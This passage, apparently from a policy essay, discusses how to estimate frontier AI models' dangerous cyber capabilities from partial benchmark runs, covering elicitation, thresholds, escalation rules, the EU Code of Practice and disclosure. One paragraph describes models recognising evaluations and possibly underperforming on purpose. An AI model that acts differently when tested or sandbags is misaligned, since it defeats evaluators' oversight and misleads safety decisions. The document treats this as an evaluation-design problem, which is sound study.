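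According to *Section 3* (2026), part of an independent summary of the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran only 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges because of infrastructure constraints. The model solved all 35 in every attempt. A companion page, *Cybench*, reports ten attempts per challenge, compared with 30 for earlier Claude models. The 35 challenges were not a random sample, so the results put no statistical limit on the model's performance on the other five, and its score on the full suite could be anywhere from 87.5 to 100 per cent.

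## From an estimated score to a safety decision

Even an exact full-suite score can't show on its own that a model is safe to release. Suppose the evaluator in the 200-task example runs 40 random tasks, the model solves three, and the developer releases it without further tests. That decision rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The estimate is close to the full-suite score.
2. The full-suite score reflects what the model can do when skilled people try hard to get the most out of it.
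3. The suite represents the dangerous capability, so a model with a low score lacks that capability.
4. The alarm threshold of 20 per cent separates acceptable risk from unacceptable risk.

Confidence intervals, held-out tests and leave-one-out errors provide evidence about whether the estimate is close to the full-suite score, but not about the other three premises. After three successes in 40 tasks, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model would solve at most 34 of the full 200, but the calculation would be the same whatever the tasks tested.

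The estimate can be badly wrong if it relies on a surrogate and the new model is stronger than the source models. Drawing the tasks at random avoids that problem, but no way of choosing tasks strengthens the other premises.

### Getting the most out of the model

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through its prompts, tools, harness and token budget. These choices can determine the result. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures on AISI's simulated network attack. Two groups' scores for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym differed by almost 5 points. The effect isn't always large, and changing the prompts and tools made no significant difference in the joint exercise by national AI institutes.

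OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, treats the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. One reason is that people keep finding better tools and prompts after the test. An evaluator could support the claim that a score reflects a model's full ability by showing that the score stops rising as the token budget grows and that several good harnesses give similar results. The framework also calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

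Models can also recognise a test. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both have sections on metagaming in evaluations, which means reasoning about the test itself, such as whether the scenario is real. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its full-suite score is misleading, and estimating that score more accurately doesn't fix the problem. A model might even underperform deliberately, in which case its failures on the sampled tasks would correctly predict failures on the rest.

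### From hacking puzzles to real attacks

Developers usually worry about attacks on real systems, but they often test for them with puzzles. Jackson and colleagues describe how Meta's framework links one outcome Meta wants to prevent, a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, to the ability to reliably solve complex hacking challenges at a professional's level. The link is a reasonable guess, but an agent with that ability could still trigger alarms on a defended network. Damage could also come from an agent that is poor at puzzles but tries well-known attacks on thousands of badly protected systems.

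In the part of the joint exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used only simulated tools so that an agent's actions could not harm anyone. It acknowledged that this made the test less realistic. The institutes also had to rewrite questions from chat benchmarks as tasks because few public datasets for agents existed. These choices were sensible for an exercise about testing methods, but they would weaken any argument that an agent is safe to deploy.

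Evaluators need evidence from outside a suite to show that it represents the danger. They can have experts attack realistic networks with the model's help, or measure how much better people with basic training do with the model than without it. They can also check whether models with higher suite scores do better in those trials. If not, a low suite score offers little reassurance.

### Where to put the threshold

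Jackson and colleagues found that many cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about harm. The harm a model can do depends on who uses it and how well their targets are defended. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. A score on a hacking suite could not have shown how many people would try this or how many targets would be unprepared.

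One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which link quantities such as an attacker's skill, a model's abilities and the strength of defences through conditional probabilities. A new test result would then change the estimated risk by some amount, which is more informative than whether the model has passed a single cut-off. However, this approach requires many probabilities that are hard to measure, and experts would have to guess some of them.

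The developers' own thresholds are also changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical cyber threshold. Choosing a cut-off, such as 20 per cent of a suite, is a further judgement, which the developer should justify separately from the evidence about the score.

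### Presence and absence

One well-documented success may be enough to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to complete a particular 20-hour attack without help. The evaluator has to check that the agent didn't find a leaked answer, exploit a faulty checker or receive help. Weak elicitation doesn't undermine a genuine success, because better tools are unlikely to make the model less capable.

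Showing that a capability is absent is much harder, because every failure has several possible explanations. The prompt may have been poor, the token cap too low, or the virtual machine broken, or the model may have failed by chance. The model might also have succeeded on a task outside the sample.

Even an average score has some of this asymmetry. Once the model has solved 40 of the 200 hacking tasks, its full-suite score is at least 20 per cent, but the evaluator has to see 161 failures to be certain that the score is below 20 per cent.

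Some thresholds require more than one success. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A single exploit would not show that a model can do this, but it would be a good reason to look for more.

### In defence of partial evaluation

A full evaluation relies on the same premises about elicitation, the suite and the threshold, so most objections to clearing a model on 40 tasks apply equally to clearing it on 200. Suppose an evaluator is 95 per cent sure that the estimate is close enough and 90 per cent sure of each of the other three premises. If these doubts are independent, the probability that all four premises hold is 69 per cent. Running the other 160 tasks would raise this to 73 per cent. If better elicitation instead made the evaluator 98 per cent sure that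 the score reflected the model's abilities, the probability would rise to 75 per cent with only the original 40 tasks.

Running only some of the tasks frees up tokens for better elicitation. Suppose a model would solve 34 of the 200 tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt, and 50 with a cap of 50 million. If most attempts reach the cap, running all 200 tasks with the lower cap takes about as many tokens as running 40 with the higher one. The full run gives a score of 17 per cent, which is below the alarm threshold, so the evaluator wrongly clears the model. If the evaluator instead runs 40 random tasks with the higher cap, and clears the model if it solves three or fewer, the chance of wrongly clearing it is about 0.2 per cent.

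The evaluator could also use the resources saved to run repeated trials, which matter most when a single success in several attempts would be dangerous. This defence works only if the evaluator actually uses those resources for better tests.

A partial evaluation is easier to justify as a screen, where a worrying result leads to more testing instead of a final verdict. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach to Astra. On 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concludes from further evaluations that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The early results were enough to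 justify precautions before OpenAI had established that Astra had the capability.

### An escalation rule for the 200 tasks

A simple rule for the hacking suite is to run 40 random tasks and clear the model if it solves at most three. Otherwise the evaluator runs the remaining 160 tasks and uses the full-suite score. A model that would solve only ten of the 200 tasks is usually cleared after the first 40, so testing it takes about 59 runs on average.

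Whether three is the right limit depends on the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss, which means clearing a dangerous model. Suppose nine models in ten are harmless and would solve 10 tasks, while the tenth is dangerous and would solve 40. A false alarm leads to 160 extra runs, which cost $1,600 at AISI's average of $10 per run. The table shows which rule has the lowest expected cost for different costs of a miss.

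| Clear the model after 40 tasks if it solves | Harmless models that get the full run | Dangerous models cleared by mistake | Cheapest rule if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three | 12% | 1.8% | $35,000 to $220,000 |
| At most two | 32% | 0.4% | $220,000 to $1.3 million |
| At most one | 63% | 0.06% | $1.3 million to $7 million |
| None | 90% | 0.004% | $7 million to $35 million |
| Never clear on 40 tasks | 100% | 0% | More than $35 million |

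If a miss has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, its expected cost is $100 million. On these figures, a full run is so cheap compared with the possible harm that the usual 5 per cent error rate would be far too lenient. The evaluator should therefore run the whole suite on every model before release.

A false alarm can cost much more than the extra runs if the developer delays a release or takes precautions in the meantime. OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. If a false alarm cost $1.6 million instead of $1,600, every amount in the last column would be a thousand times larger, and a limit of three would be the cheapest rule for misses that cost between $35 million and $220 million.

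A miss also does less harm during training, because a full run before release will probably catch it. A screen therefore makes the most sense at this stage. The developer can test many versions of the model on the subset, then run the full suite on the final version and any others that look worrying.

The evaluator should also start the full run if the model solves any of the 60 tasks that every earlier model failed. This sends more harmless models to the full run, but it catches some dangerous ones that solve few tasks overall. If the token budget or harness was limited in the first run, the full run should use a larger budget or a better harness, because otherwise it will repeat any mistakes in elicitation. The evaluator would then have to rerun the first 40 tasks so that all 200 results come from the same protocol.

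### Developer frameworks and the EU Code

Current rules allow a screen but give little guidance on how accurate it has to be. OpenAI's framework requires every model it covers to go through automated "Scalable Evaluations" before deployment. The company sets an indicative threshold for each evaluation in advance. If the results are below these thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "Deep Dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

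Inexpensive automated tests can therefore be enough to clear a model, even though OpenAI says they measure proxies. The framework's section on measuring capabilities sets no minimum sample size and does not address running only part of a suite. A developer could comply by running every item of a very short suite.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly had two stages, a preliminary assessment followed by a comprehensive one. The July 2026 version instead relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to set out its evidence and reasoning about the level of risk. That version's main sections contain no rule on sample sizes or partial runs. Anthropic could presumably include a partial result in a Risk Report, and readers would have to judge how much weight it deserved.

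The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, is more specific. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the Code agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points, for example after a certain amount of training. These don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluations, so a partial run is acceptable. Worrying results should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, has the same two levels.

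Before a model goes on the EU market, the developer has to complete a full risk assessment with rigorous evaluations. The Code doesn't expressly forbid partial runs even for this assessment. Its examples of rigour include using large enough samples and measuring statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. A large enough random sample with an exact interval could probably meet this standard. A prediction from anchor items would be much harder to defend for a model stronger than all the source models.

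The Code also has requirements that no accuracy estimate can satisfy. Developers have to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, include open-ended testing, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin should allow for possible under-elicitation and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer who uses partial runs therefore has good reason to record how far each estimate was from the later full result.

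Partial runs are poorly suited to one of the Code's exemptions, which lets a developer skip outside evaluations if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin of error. If both models attempt the same 40 hacking tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is not negligible.

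The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, as its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Among other things, it can demand information, request access to a model for evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. In principle, the Commission could use that access to run the tasks that a developer had left out.

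### What to disclose

Developers already publish some details of their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures by eight developers with the Code's requirements. Its examples include flexible token limits in cyber tests and success within five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Code requires developers to give the EU's AI Office all relevant results, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

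A partial evaluation calls for more detail. The developer should disclose:

- the size of the full suite, the harness, tools, token cap, number of attempts and scoring rule, and whether the evaluator fixed them before the first run;
- how the evaluator chose the tasks, each task's chance of selection, and any tasks that had no chance;
- crashed runs and discarded tasks, with the reasons;
- the raw number of successes, alongside any predicted or corrected score;
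- the source models behind any surrogate, how many surrogates or subsets the developer tried, and the error on models stronger than the sources;
- how the evaluator calculated the interval, whether it includes trial noise, and when the evaluator planned to stop;
- the results on tasks that no earlier model had solved;
- the rule for moving to a full run, and whether the results triggered it;
- the evidence that the elicitation was strong, that the suite represents the danger, and that the threshold is in the right place.

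Publishing the tasks could help attackers or make the suite less useful for testing later models, but the developer can still show the tasks to regulators and outside evaluators.

A developer could summarise the result of the hacking example in three sentences. The model solved three of 40 tasks drawn at random from a fixed suite of 200, with one attempt of up to 50 million tokens at each. At 95 per cent confidence, it would solve at most 34 of the 200 under the same conditions. The model failed all 12 of the sampled tasks that no earlier model had solved, but at the same confidence level it might solve as many as 11 of the 60 such tasks in the full suite.
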